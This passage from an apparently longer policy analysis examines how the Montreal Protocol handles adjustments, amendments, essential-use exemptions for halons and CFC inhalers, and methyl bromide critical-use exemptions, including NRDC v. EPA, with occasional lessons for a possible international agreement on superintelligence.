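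The London meeting produced both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment for CFCs and halons took effect for every party on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. The amendment, which added more CFCs and two solvents to the treaty, took effect on 10 August 1992, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Slow ratification can also weaken later adjustments. The Copenhagen Amendment brought HCFCs under control, but 13 of the 191 parties had not ratified it by the 2007 meeting. The parties could not tighten HCFC limits for those countries because they had not accepted any.

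HFCs, the climate-warming gases that companies adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs, are the clearest example of a gap in the lists. At the 2007 meeting, environmental groups warned that a faster HCFC phase-out might lead to more HFCs. The parties responded by encouraging alternatives that are better for the climate, but they could not cap HFCs by adjustment because HFCs were not controlled substances.

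Adding HFCs to the treaty's lists required the Kigali Amendment, which the parties agreed in October 2016 and which came into force at the start of 2019. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) reported that 60 of the treaty's 197 parties had ratified it by November 2018. The treaty's current text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), requires most industrialised countries to reduce HFCs in steps from 90% of their baseline in 2019 to 15% in 2036. The parties can change those figures by adjustment now that HFCs are on the lists.

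This division of labour is sensible. States agreed to be bound by changes to a limit without consenting to each one, but only for chemicals they had already agreed to control. The same division would be a weakness in an agreement on AI, where developers might find a way to build dangerous systems that the original definitions did not cover. It took thirteen months after the Kigali meeting, until November 2017, for enough countries to ratify the amendment so that it could start in 2019, and AI can change a great deal in thirteen months.

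The same division applies to loosening a ban. The parties would have to amend the treaty to remove all controls on a chemical, and countries that did not ratify the amendment would keep their old obligations. If the parties only wanted to allow more of the chemical, they could use an adjustment, which would bind every country within months. In either case, Article 2(11) lets a country keep stricter rules at home. This helps if the country is worried about its own farmers or factories, but would do little to protect it from a superintelligence in another country's data centre.

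### The adjustment that loosened a limit

In 2018 the parties used the adjustment procedure to make a control less strict. Industrialised countries were to stop producing and consuming HCFCs from 2020, except for 0.5% a year to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* also allowed them to use that 0.5% to service existing fire-protection equipment, as a solvent in making rocket engines, and in medical sprays for burns. The parties added an essential-use clause so that they could permit more later. They made the same changes for developing countries, whose phase-out was due in 2030.

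The parties had prepared for this in 2007, when they agreed to the faster phase-out and also promised to review by 2015 whether industrialised countries needed the servicing allowance and exemptions for essential uses. The review therefore did not depend on anyone admitting that the original limit had been a mistake.

The technology panel reported in 2018 that industrialised countries would still need HCFCs after 2020 for laboratory use, fire-protection equipment and what UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* calls "some other niche applications". The United States proposed one adjustment, and Australia and Canada proposed another. At the meeting in Quito, Russia asked for the adjustment to cover the medical sprays and the rocket solvents.

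The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that Nigeria feared many other countries would make requests, and that Switzerland questioned whether a servicing allowance was the right approach. Some developing countries with very hot climates wanted to keep using HCFCs for cooling after 2025. Others objected that this would amount to open-ended permission, and the parties agreed only to look into it. The adjustment took effect on 21 June 2019, six months after the Secretary-General notified governments.

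The parties were cautious: they kept the limit at 0.5%, expiring at the end of 2029, and only let countries use it for more purposes. The essential-use clause has no such ceiling, though each use still needs the parties' agreement. The parties also asked the technology panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on how much recycled HCFC was available and whether alternatives had appeared. Governments that wanted to relax a ban on AI in stages could copy much of this, including the planned review, the fixed end date and the later expert checks.

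The reason for the change is much less useful as a precedent. The panel had found that some people still needed HCFCs, not that HCFCs were safer than previously thought. A ban on superintelligence that ends when scientists agree it is safe would have to loosen because of evidence of safety, and none of the treaty's adjustments seems to have loosened a limit on those grounds.

The nearest case is methyl bromide in 1995, though there the parties did the opposite. Each controlled substance has an official figure for how much ozone it destroys relative to a common CFC, and countries use these figures to calculate their totals. The parties lowered methyl bromide's figure from 0.7 to 0.6, meaning they now considered it somewhat less harmful. They still considered it harmful enough to ban, and at the same meeting they agreed for the first time to phase it out in industrialised countries, by 2010.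 Two years later they moved the date to 2005.

Governments also found it easier to be generous with HCFCs because a small extra quantity does little extra harm. Allowing one superintelligence to be built could be far more dangerous than allowing the use of a few more tonnes of a gas, and governments might not be able to correct a mistake at the next meeting.

Once the limit on a chemical has an essential-use clause, the parties can permit a particular use by an ordinary decision instead of an adjustment. At the Quito meeting they immediately did this for HCFCs, adding them to a worldwide exemption for laboratory work.

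## Halons and asthma inhalers: the essential-use test in practice

The parties adopted the essential-use test in Copenhagen in 1992, at the same meeting where they brought forward the phase-out of CFCs and halons. In the first large case, they refused every request to make new halons in 1994, and owners of fire-protection systems had to rely on existing supplies. In the second, they permitted new CFCs for asthma inhalers every year from 1996 to 2015.

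### The four conditions

Under *Decision IV/25*, a government that wants an exemption has to show four things:

1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
2. No available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for the environment and health.
3. The users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions from it.
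4. Existing stocks of banked or recycled material cannot supply enough of the substance at sufficient quality, bearing in mind that developing countries need some of it too.

A use counts as essential if it meets the first two conditions, but it must also meet the other two before anyone may make or import more of the chemical for it. The parties could separate the two decisions because a phase-out under the treaty covers production and trade, not use. Someone who owns a halon system from before the phase-out can keep it and refill it with recycled halon without permission. A use can therefore be vital to people's safety and still not qualify for new production.

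The parties did not define how expensive an alternative must be to count as economically infeasible, and left each applicant to make its own case. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned applicants in *Nominations for Exemptions to the Production and Import Phaseout* (1994) that the burden of proof was on the nominating country.

The parties also expected exemptions to be temporary. They asked the technology panel to advise on how long each use would last and how to make alternatives available sooner, and to keep checking which uses should no longer qualify.

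### From nomination to decision

The yearly timetable is in the technology panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) and has hardly changed since. China's request for CFCs to make inhalers in 2014, for example, had to pass through these stages:

1. The manufacturers had to convince their own government, because only a party to the treaty can nominate a use.
2. The government had to send the nomination to the Ozone Secretariat by 31 January 2013 and name experts who could answer questions about it.
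3. The panel's medical committee checked the nomination against the parties' criteria.
4. The panel reviewed the committee's report. By 30 April it had to either recommend the nomination or report that it was unable to do so.
5. In the middle of the year, the Open-ended Working Group, in which the parties prepare their annual meeting, considered the panel's report and could suggest a decision.
6. The Meeting of the Parties decided in October. It could have attached conditions.
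7. The government could then authorise its manufacturers to obtain the CFCs. They still had to find a willing supplier, since an exemption permits production but doesn't oblige anyone to produce.

China received 235.05 tonnes, according to the *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties*.

Governments turn down some requests before the panel sees them. In May 1993 the EPA invited applications for chemicals to be made in 1996. It received 20 and rejected several. Two applicants wanted CFCs to service air conditioners, but the EPA concluded they could manage with recycled CFCs and converted equipment if they took all the feasible steps before the phase-out. The United States then nominated inhalers and some other medical products, a bonding agent for the Space Shuttle, wasp killers, a specialised polymer application and laboratory work.

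Together with other countries' requests, this gave the panel more than 200 specific uses to review. In March 1994 it recommended exemptions for inhalers, the Space Shuttle and laboratories. It found that each of the other uses failed at least one condition, and it pointed to existing alternatives for several of the American ones.

In an emergency, a government that cannot wait for the next annual Meeting of the Parties can apply to the Ozone Secretariat. After consulting the panel, the Secretariat may authorise up to 20 tonnes, if possible by transferring part of an existing exemption. The next Meeting then reviews the case. A note to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, a list of exemptions for 1998 and 1999, mentions one such authorisation, which gave the United States three tonnes of a CFC for a sterile talc spray in 1997. Officials can grant these permissions without a vote by governments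 only because the parties delegated that power to them and capped it at a small quantity.

### Halons for 1994

Halons put out fires without soaking or corroding what they protect, so people installed them in aircraft, computer rooms and military vehicles. About a dozen governments asked for exemptions for 1994, the first year industrialised countries could not make new halon. The EPA had received more than ten applications, but the United States did not ask for an exemption because it worked with the applicants to meet their near-term needs in other ways.

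The panel and its halon committee found that for each nomination, either an alternative existed or stored halon would cover the near-term need. They recommended none of the requests, and in November 1993 the parties unanimously agreed. In *Decision V/14* they concluded that industrialised countries did not need to produce or import any halon for essential uses in 1994, because there were feasible alternatives for "most applications" and enough banked and recycled halon of sufficient quality.

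The word "most" matters because the parties did not find that everyone could do without halon. Nobody argued that fire protection on an aircraft was inessential. The parties refused exemptions to users who had no alternative solely under the fourth condition, which required that existing stocks be unable to meet the need. The next year only France asked for an exemption, for 1995, and the panel did not recommend it either.

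Halon was an easy case in some respects. A fire-protection system releases its gas only in a fire, a test or a leak, so much of the halon already sold was still in cylinders. Anyone who replaced a system could pass the halon on to someone who still needed it. The refusal probably encouraged this trade, because owners then knew that no new supply was coming. The case was also easier because the United States had dealt with its own applicants at home and had no request to defend.

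The parties later made an exception for Russia, allowing it 352 tonnes of halon in 1996 and less each year until 2000, when they allowed 90 tonnes, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*. The 1998 exemption was for halon-2402, a type used mainly in the former Soviet Union. Western stocks of other halons would have been of little use for equipment designed for halon-2402.

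### Inhalers, 1996 to 2015

A metered-dose inhaler is a pressurised can that sprays a measured amount of medicine into the lungs. For decades CFCs provided the pressure. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998) put worldwide use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for some 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each. Patients released the gas every time they used the inhaler, so there was no large stock in old equipment to recycle.

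Treating asthma and chronic lung disease clearly met the health requirement. The dispute was about whether alternatives were available. Companies could use a different propellant or a dry powder, but they had to redevelop each product and convince medicines regulators that it worked, and patients needed the old inhalers until then.

The table shows the amount of CFCs that the parties authorised each year, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. Most of it was for inhalers, but the totals include some for other uses, such as Russian rockets.

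| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | 2006 | 2,039 |
| 1997 | 13,531 | 2007 | 1,928 |
| 1998 | 11,989 | 2008 | 937 |
| 1999 | 9,882 | 2009 | 682 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2001 | 6,793 | 2011 | 1,263 |
| 2002 | 7,134 | 2012 | 908 |
| 2003 | 7,049 | 2013 | 696 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 2014 | 532 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 2015 | 258 |

The total halved in five years and then stopped falling. For 2002, the United States obtained 550 tonnes on top of the 2,900 it already had. Ukraine joined the list that year, and Russia returned to it after three years without a CFC exemption. The European Union's amount rose from 2,579 tonnes in 2003 to 3,928 in 2004. But the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, which covers exemptions for 2002 to 2004, notes that Australia cut its requests for 2001 and 2002 from about 75 tonnes a year to 11. Ukraine received all it had asked for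 on condition that it used the CFCs only for inhalers, and the parties wanted more information about its request for 2003.

Part of the problem was that the parties had accepted CFC inhalers in general as an essential use. As long as some patients had no alternative, a company could keep making CFC versions of a drug that other companies already sold without CFCs. From 2000, the parties divided this category into smaller ones.

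The parties started with new products. Under Decision XII/2 of 2000, a CFC inhaler approved after that year did not count as essential unless it met the first two conditions itself. The parties defined a product by its brand or company, its active ingredient and its strength, so a company could not introduce a new version under an old permission. They also encouraged governments to write national strategies for switching to CFC-free inhalers, and let each country declare that CFCs were no longer essential for particular drugs. *Annex I*, a list of such declarations by European countries, shows that Austria and Belgium ruled out CFCs for all eleven quick-relief drugs in one class. Countries that exported inhalers were supposed to request less CFC to reflect these declarations.

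These measures evidently did not satisfy the parties. In Decision XIV/5 (reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat), they noted "with concern" in 2002 that some countries were switching slowly, and they wanted clearer data on who was using CFCs and for what.

In 2003 the parties adopted Decision XV/5, under which an industrialised country would receive no CFCs for any essential use after the start of the 2005 meeting unless it had submitted a plan to end the use of CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol. Salbutamol is a common drug for relieving asthma attacks. The plan had to give a date after which the government would stop requesting CFCs for these inhalers. Governments also had to specify the drug, intended market and quantity for each use they nominated, so that the committee could review each separately. A year later the parties told governments to take account of manufacturers'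 stocks, with the aim of keeping those stocks to no more than one year's supply.

The authorised total fell by 57% between 2004 and 2005. The new rules probably helped by making it harder to ask for CFCs when a good alternative was on sale. But the fall came before the deadline for the salbutamol plans, and CFC-free inhalers were also becoming more widely available, so the totals alone cannot show how much of the fall the rules caused.

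In the United States, some of the harder decisions were domestic. The Food and Drug Administration had to decide which CFC inhalers were still essential under American law, and its first proposal received about 9,600 comments, more than almost any other in its history. The EPA then allocated companies shares of the quantity that the parties had authorised. The EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers* explains that the agency could not allocate more than that quantity, but it could allocate less. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) allocated 1,820 of the 1,902 tonnes authorised for that year, the EPA's rule for 2006 allocated 1,002 of 1,100, and its rule for 2007 allocated only 167 of 1,000. The amount the parties authorised for 2007 was therefore about six times what the American government thought companies should have.

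The total rose again in 2010 because developing countries reached their own phase-out date. UNEP's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) had examined how earlier decisions could apply to these countries, and the parties had then extended the procedure to them. Nine developing countries received CFCs for 2010, and China received the most, at 972 tonnes. Five of the nine, including India and Egypt, do not appear in the list again. The developing countries started fourteen years after the industrialised countries, when others had largely solved the technical problems, and most of them needed far less time.

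By the end, the parties were renewing exemptions while admitting that the case for them was weakening. In *Decision XXV/2*, on CFCs for 2014, they recalled that an inhaler does not qualify if a feasible and acceptable alternative exists, and noted the panel's conclusion that satisfactory alternatives existed for some drugs. They then authorised CFCs for China and Russia. This could be consistent, since an alternative for one drug does not help a patient who depends on another. They repeated these points in *Decision XXVI/2*, on CFCs for 2015. By then only one country was still requesting CFCs for inhalers, according to IPAC, a consortium of inhaler manufacturers. That country was China, which received 183 tonnes in the last exemption for inhalers.

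Over the twenty years the parties authorised about 101,000 tonnes of CFCs, enough for roughly ten years of inhalers at the rate of the late 1990s. The totals stalled between 2001 and 2004, which suggests that a stricter policy might have ended the exemptions sooner. But ending them too soon would have left people without medicine they needed to breathe, so governments had good reason to be patient. Because each exemption expired, governments had to look at the evidence again before renewing it, and they eventually stopped granting renewals.

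### How often the parties followed the panel

In the first halon round, the parties followed the panel's advice on every nomination. The rate for later years is much harder to calculate because the Ozone Secretariat's official list gives the amounts the parties authorised, but not the amounts governments requested or the panel recommended. Calculating it would require comparing every nomination with that year's panel report and decision.

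The EPA's 1994 notice lists panel recommendations of about 3,457 tonnes of CFCs for American inhalers in 1996 and 3,178 in 1997. The parties' final authorisations for the United States were higher, at 4,263 and 4,659 tonnes. This difference does not show that the parties overruled the panel, because the notice covers only one consortium and one company, and the final figures may include other applicants or later requests that the panel also supported.

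The parties stayed close to the panel's advice on the Space Shuttle. NASA and its contractor Thiokol used methyl chloroform, another ozone-depleting solvent, to bond parts of the Shuttle. The panel recommended 56.8 tonnes a year from 1996 to 2001, and the parties authorised between 58 and 61 tonnes for the United States in each of those years. They were stricter than the panel on laboratory chemicals, granting a two-year exemption when it had recommended three years.

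Even a complete count of how often the parties followed the panel's advice could mislead. In response to South Africa's nomination for 1999, the panel recommended 246 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers, but the parties never authorised them because the country had been reclassified as a developing one and withdrew its request. This would appear in a simple count as a rejection of the panel's advice. A count could also overstate agreement, because a government that expects a bad report can drop or reduce its request beforehand.

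### Rockets and laboratories

Russia's space industry used the solvent CFC-113, and the parties approved this use in decisions separate from those on inhalers. Russia's exemptions for 2014 totalled 297 tonnes of CFCs, of which 212 were for inhalers, so 85 were for rockets. The 75 tonnes it received for 2015 must all have been for rockets, since China was by then the only country seeking CFCs for inhalers. Russia received no exemption for later years.

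An exemption can end on schedule while its users still depend on a harmful substance, even if it is less harmful than the one they gave up. Russia had rocket solvents added to the 2018 adjustment for HCFCs. In 2014, IPAC, speaking for inhaler companies, congratulated the parties on nearly completing the switch from CFCs and urged them to protect patients' access to HFC inhalers when they considered controls on HFCs. Both industries gave up one chemical and then sought permission to use another that the parties already limited or soon would.

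Only the laboratory exemption has become permanent. Scientists use small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals to calibrate instruments, extract substances from samples and study the chemicals' effects on health. Some official testing standards require a particular chemical. To avoid setting a quota for each country, the panel proposed a worldwide exemption with no stated quantity, limited to very pure chemicals in small containers.

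The parties first granted the laboratory-use exemption for two years and then extended it repeatedly. In 2019 they extended it indefinitely but kept the right to review it, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* explains. No laboratory or government has to apply for it.

The worldwide exemption for laboratory uses has probably lasted mainly because no applicant has to justify it. Inhaler manufacturers had to regularly submit a quantity, a use and an explanation, which the medical committee could compare with their previous request. With a worldwide exemption, the panel has no applicant to question about the search for alternatives. Since 2019 the exemption has continued unless the parties decide to end it, whereas before it would have lapsed without their renewal. Because the parties usually decide by consensus, a few governments could probably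 keep it in place. An AI agreement with open-ended research permits would likewise put the burden on those who wanted to end the permits.

The parties have kept some control by removing particular tests from the exemption once other methods were available. They have also asked the panel to work with the organisations that write testing standards. A government can still nominate a removed use through the ordinary process. China seems to have done this to obtain 80 tonnes of the solvent carbon tetrachloride for 2015 and smaller amounts until 2018. This seems a reasonable compromise for laboratory chemicals, because the quantities are small and reviewing every minor use each year would take up much of the experts' time. The same approach would have been much riskier for inhalers, which needed thousands of tonnes.

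### Halon again

Governments appear to have nominated no essential uses in 2025 or 2026. The panel reviews such requests in its yearly progress report, and the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) contains none. The last exemption on the official list is for carbon tetrachloride in China in 2018. The next request may well be for halon, more than thirty years after the parties turned down the first halon requests.

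Aircraft still depend on halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo compartments. The panel's fire-suppression committee now expects the available stock to run out in 2035, give or take four years. In 2015 it thought the stock might last until 2056.

The committee has learned that the total stock of halon overstates how much can be bought. In 2022 the world had about 34,000 tonnes of halon 1301, but only about 7,600 tonnes were available to buyers. Much of the rest was in working systems, and when one leaks or goes off, its owner refills it from the available supply. Old ships have also supplied less than expected. A 2015 estimate was that shipbreaking could yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but yards in Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over three years. Halon is now so valuable that shipowners often remove the cylinders before scrapping a ship, and thieves sometimes steal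 them. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the parties noted with concern in 2025 that some people were destroying halon to earn carbon credits.

That autumn the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, encouraged governments to work with the panel on halon supplies, including a possible essential-use nomination for cargo compartments. ICAO had also dropped a 2024 cut-off for halon in the cargo compartments of entirely new aircraft designs because possible restrictions on PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorine compounds, had made the future of the leading replacement uncertain. It planned to set a new date. In *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025), the panel warned that aviation was committing itself to at least another fifty years of halon.

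A nomination would easily meet the safety condition, and once the stock ran out it would also meet the condition on supplies. The parties would have more reason to question whether the industry had tried hard enough to find an alternative. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2026* (2026) reports that delegates welcomed some countries' approval of a chemical called 2-BTP as a replacement. Two months earlier, however, the panel had reported that no aircraft manufacturer had yet approved the blend proposed for cargo compartments. Certifying anything new for an aircraft takes many years, so the delay is partly excusable. Still, the test is awkward because an industry that has failed to replace a chemical can truthfully say that it has no alternative.

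The procedure may also need to change. The parties designed it for governments that can predict how much of a chemical their companies will need each year, as they could with inhalers. Airlines have their aircraft serviced at more than a hundred major sites worldwide, and the panel doubts that each country could work out how much halon it needs each year. It has suggested that the parties consider whether to change the nomination process before anyone applies.

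## Methyl bromide: an exemption process under pressure from its applicants

Industrialised countries had to stop making and importing the pesticide methyl bromide at the start of 2005. Their governments had already asked the parties for exemptions covering about 18,700 tonnes in the first year of the ban, and the United States requested more than all the others combined. The parties judged these requests by a separate test for methyl bromide, based on market disruption rather than health, safety or the functioning of society. They could not agree on the first round of requests and had to hold an extra meeting to settle it.

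### The pesticide and its phase-out

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into the soil before planting to kill a wide range of pests. Oceans, volcanoes and forest fires release some of it naturally, and chemical companies make more. The sociologist Brian Gareau explains in *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance* (2017) that California depended on it because it let growers plant strawberries densely in the same large fields for many seasons, with little crop rotation and no increase in disease. In 2005 California grew almost 90% of American strawberries, a crop worth over $1 billion.

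UNEP's *Article 2H*, which covers methyl bromide, sets the treaty's limits for industrialised countries as a share of their 1991 level. The limit was 100% from 1995, 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003 and zero from 2005. Developing countries had until 2015 to reach zero. The parties can exempt "uses agreed by them to be critical uses" from the zero limit.

### A test about markets

The parties defined a critical use in Decision IX/6 in 1997, at the meeting where they set the 2005 deadline. The table compares their definition with the essential-use test. The wording of the first two methyl bromide conditions comes from EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

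| | Essential use | Critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Without methyl bromide there would be "a significant market disruption" |
| Alternatives | None is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for the environment and health | None available to the user is feasible, acceptable, and suitable for the crops and circumstances |
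| Conditions for new production | Users have minimised use and emissions, and stocks cannot meet the need | The same, and industrialised countries must also have research programmes on alternatives |

The biggest difference is in the first row. Growers could argue that losing methyl bromide would disrupt the strawberry market, even though nobody could seriously argue that society would stop functioning without strawberries. Decision IX/6 sets no figure for how large a disruption must be to count as significant.

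The wording also gives the applicant's government an unusual role, because a use qualifies if "the nominating Party determines" that it meets the first two conditions. In practice the methyl bromide committee checks the government's claims, although a literal reading would let a government certify its own farmers. Article 2H also requires the parties to agree that the use is critical. The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, according to UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). It can also report that it cannot assess a request and ask for more information.

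Both tests consider whether an alternative is economically feasible, but for methyl bromide the answer depends much more on the individual user. In 2024, for example, Canada asked for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Nurseries in other countries had switched to other treatments, but the island's government was worried about its groundwater and accepted only mixtures containing methyl bromide for treating soil. Growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up. The committee recommended the full amount. That was probably fair to the nursery, although Canadian authorities could have changed the local rule that was part of the obstacle.

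### Fumigation that needs no exemption

Quarantine and pre-shipment uses do not count towards the limits. Quarantine fumigation keeps pests from spreading to new places, and pre-shipment fumigation prepares goods for export under official rules. A country can use any amount of methyl bromide for either purpose, and no panel reviews whether the use is necessary.

These uses consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, according to UNEP's *Progress Report* (2026). The concentration of methyl bromide in the air fell while countries phased out the controlled uses, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. Pre-shipment makes up roughly 35% of the exempt use, and the technology panel told the parties in 2025 that alternatives are available for most of it. Some countries have cut their exempt use without any treaty limit. New Zealand reported 857 tonnes in 2021 and 26 in 2024, though part of the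 reduction came from having logs fumigated on arrival in India.

The exclusion also gives governments a reason to classify a use as quarantine. The United States is the only party that classifies soil treatment in plant nurseries this way. A 2009 estimate put this use at up to 1,476 tonnes. For the same year, the Prince Edward Island nursery had to go through the whole exemption process for about 7.5 tonnes. American use seems to have fallen since, but the committee has no accurate figures. An AI agreement that left "safety research" outside its limits would create the same incentive, since a laboratory could describe much of its work that way.

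### The American request for 2005

The EPA invited applications in May 2002, and its biologists and economists decided which to include. In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The EPA puts the request at 39% of the country's baseline. The limit for 2003 and 2004 was 30%, so the request for the first year of the ban was larger than what the treaty had allowed the year before.

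Gareau recorded remarks that David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made to the parties in Nairobi in November 2003. Doniger accused one country of trying to reverse a 70% reduction that it had already achieved, and said the methyl bromide committee had found inadequate support for two-thirds of the American request. The American delegation warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that allowed it to make progress in international bodies. The parties were supposed to be judging market disruption and alternatives, and the warning, though it may have been true, was about neither.

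The parties deadlocked and called an extraordinary meeting in Montreal for March 2004. There, according to Gareau's notes, the committee supported a suggestion from the American delegation and recommended that the parties grant the exemptions. A European Union delegate complained that the committee's co-chair was making recommendations "as though it were some kind of auction system". The notes are brief excerpts chosen by a critic, and the committee may have received better evidence since its earlier report. Still, at least one major party thought the experts had started to bargain.

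The parties approved all sixteen American uses, totaling 8,942 tonnes. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production and imports, and expected users to take the other 1,283 from existing stocks. By the EPA's percentages, the new production was about 30% of the baseline, the same as the previous year's limit. The parties later raised the American total for 2005 to 9,553 tonnes, or 37% of the baseline.

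Campaigners disagreed about who had won. Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide in Montreal* reported that European, Latin American and other countries had rebuffed the American demands and saved the spirit of the treaty, if not its letter. Gareau writes that the size of the exemptions shocked other governments. The United States had to accept a limit on new production but obtained roughly 90% of what it had first asked for.

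The parties were also much more lenient about stocks than they had been with halons. In 1994 they refused to exempt halons because existing supplies could meet the need. UNEP reports that American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the entire American exemption for 2005. Some of this may have been meant for quarantine or customers abroad, and a government cannot always make private owners sell, but the parties counted on only 1,283 tonnes.

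The first exemptions proved too large. American users consumed 7,170 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, three-quarters of what the parties had authorised. The European Union used only 58% of its 4,393 tonnes.

### The exemptions from 2005 to 2025

The table shows how many tonnes the parties authorised for each year, calculated from the country figures in UNEP's 2024 evaluation and from the decision for 2025.

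| Year | All parties | United States | Year | All parties | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 2016 | 658 | 235 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 8,082 | 2017 | 290 | 0 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 | 2018 | 245 | 0 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 | 2019 | 117 | 0 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 | 2020 | 89 | 0 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 3,235 | 2021 | 70 | 0 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 2022 | 44 | 0 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 | 2023 | 53 | 0 |
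| 2013 | 611 | 562 | 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 | 2025 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2015 | 745 | 377 | 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Altogether the parties authorised nearly 62,000 tonnes, about two-thirds of it for the United States. The European Union received its last exemption for 2008, Japan for 2013 and the United States for 2016. The United States also asked for about three tonnes for 2017 but got none. The annual total rose in 2015 because developing countries reached their own deadline, and again in 2023 because South Africa returned after a year without an exemption.

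Some small users kept receiving exemptions for years. Australia received between 28.9 and 29.8 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2023, and Canada's amount stayed at 5.261 tonnes for six years. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/15* gave Canada, the last applicant, 3.857 tonnes for 2024. *Decision XXXVI/8* gave it 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. No government submitted a nomination in 2026, so the last critical-use exemption ended at the close of 2025.

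The figures make the switch to alternatives look faster than it was. Farmers could use up old stocks without an exemption, and the committee suspects that around 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks may remain. Recent surveys have also found people using methyl bromide for purposes that are neither exempt nor approved.

### NRDC v. EPA

When the parties granted the exemptions for 2005, they added that each country "should ensure" that it applied the criteria of Decision IX/6 and took available stocks into account. NRDC thought that the EPA had done neither, and sued. It had three main complaints about the EPA's rule for 2005:

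- The EPA authorised all 7,659 tonnes of new production without subtracting the full amount in stock, which it also refused to disclose.
- It let people without a critical use draw on the stocks, which NRDC believed the parties had reserved for critical users.
- It authorised the full 8,942 tonnes of critical uses without checking again whether farmers could manage with less.

NRDC's legal argument started from the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA exempt critical uses only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The Protocol leaves the parties to decide what to permit, so NRDC concluded that their decisions set the limits of the EPA's authority.

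The judges first had to decide whether NRDC could sue, since American courts require a plaintiff to show an injury. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The court initially dismissed the case because the yearly risk to NRDC's members seemed trivial. After a rehearing it looked at their lifetime risk instead, inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, and let the case proceed.

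NRDC then lost on the merits. In August 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. In the Protocol, the parties had only promised to agree later on which uses were critical and how much to allow. The court called this an "agreement to agree", which is usually unenforceable in contract law too. NRDC also could not defend the decisions as interpretations of unclear treaty language, because the treaty contained no details of the exemption to interpret.

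The judges illustrated this with an imaginary treaty on saving fuel. If its member countries later agreed at a meeting to lower their speed limits to 45 miles an hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. The judges also noted that the other parties to the Montreal Protocol had met again after the EPA's rule took effect, but had neither started the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States nor told it to read their decisions differently.

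The court also had a constitutional concern. If the decisions were law, Congress might have given lawmaking power to an international body, or let diplomats amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges avoided ruling on this by reading the Clean Air Act and the treaty as creating a political commitment. The Opinio Juris blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted that most commentators had focused on this passage. The passage was not part of the holding, and Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". He added that the court had not decided whether the United States must obey an international tribunal whose rulings it has promised to accept.

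The ruling means that the limit of zero and the conditions attached to exemptions are not binding in the same sense. The limit is fully binding because the parties adopted it by adjustment, and the Clean Air Act counts adjustments as part of the Protocol. Both sides in the case accepted that decisions on exemptions are not adjustments. The conditions are therefore commitments that other governments can press the United States to honour, but American citizens cannot enforce them in court unless Congress puts them into law. The EPA had kept to the tonnage that the parties permitted, so the case did not test what would happen if the agency authorised more.

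The conditions attached to a permit to build superintelligence might matter more than the permit itself. Suppose a meeting of governments let a laboratory go ahead as long as inspectors could stop the project at any time. If the inspectors' power existed only in the meeting's decision, then by the court's reasoning nobody could sue in the United States to enforce it. Negotiators could avoid this by putting the conditions in the treaty itself and requiring each country to pass a law that enforces them.

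### Gareau's critique

Gareau attended the parties' meetings from 2003 to 2006 and interviewed delegates, scientists, campaigners and industry representatives. He argues in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008) that the United States used disguised protectionism to shield its strawberry industry from foreign competitors. It could not say so openly when governments professed to believe in free markets, so its officials argued that alternatives to methyl bromide were technically and economically infeasible in California, although growers elsewhere were using them.

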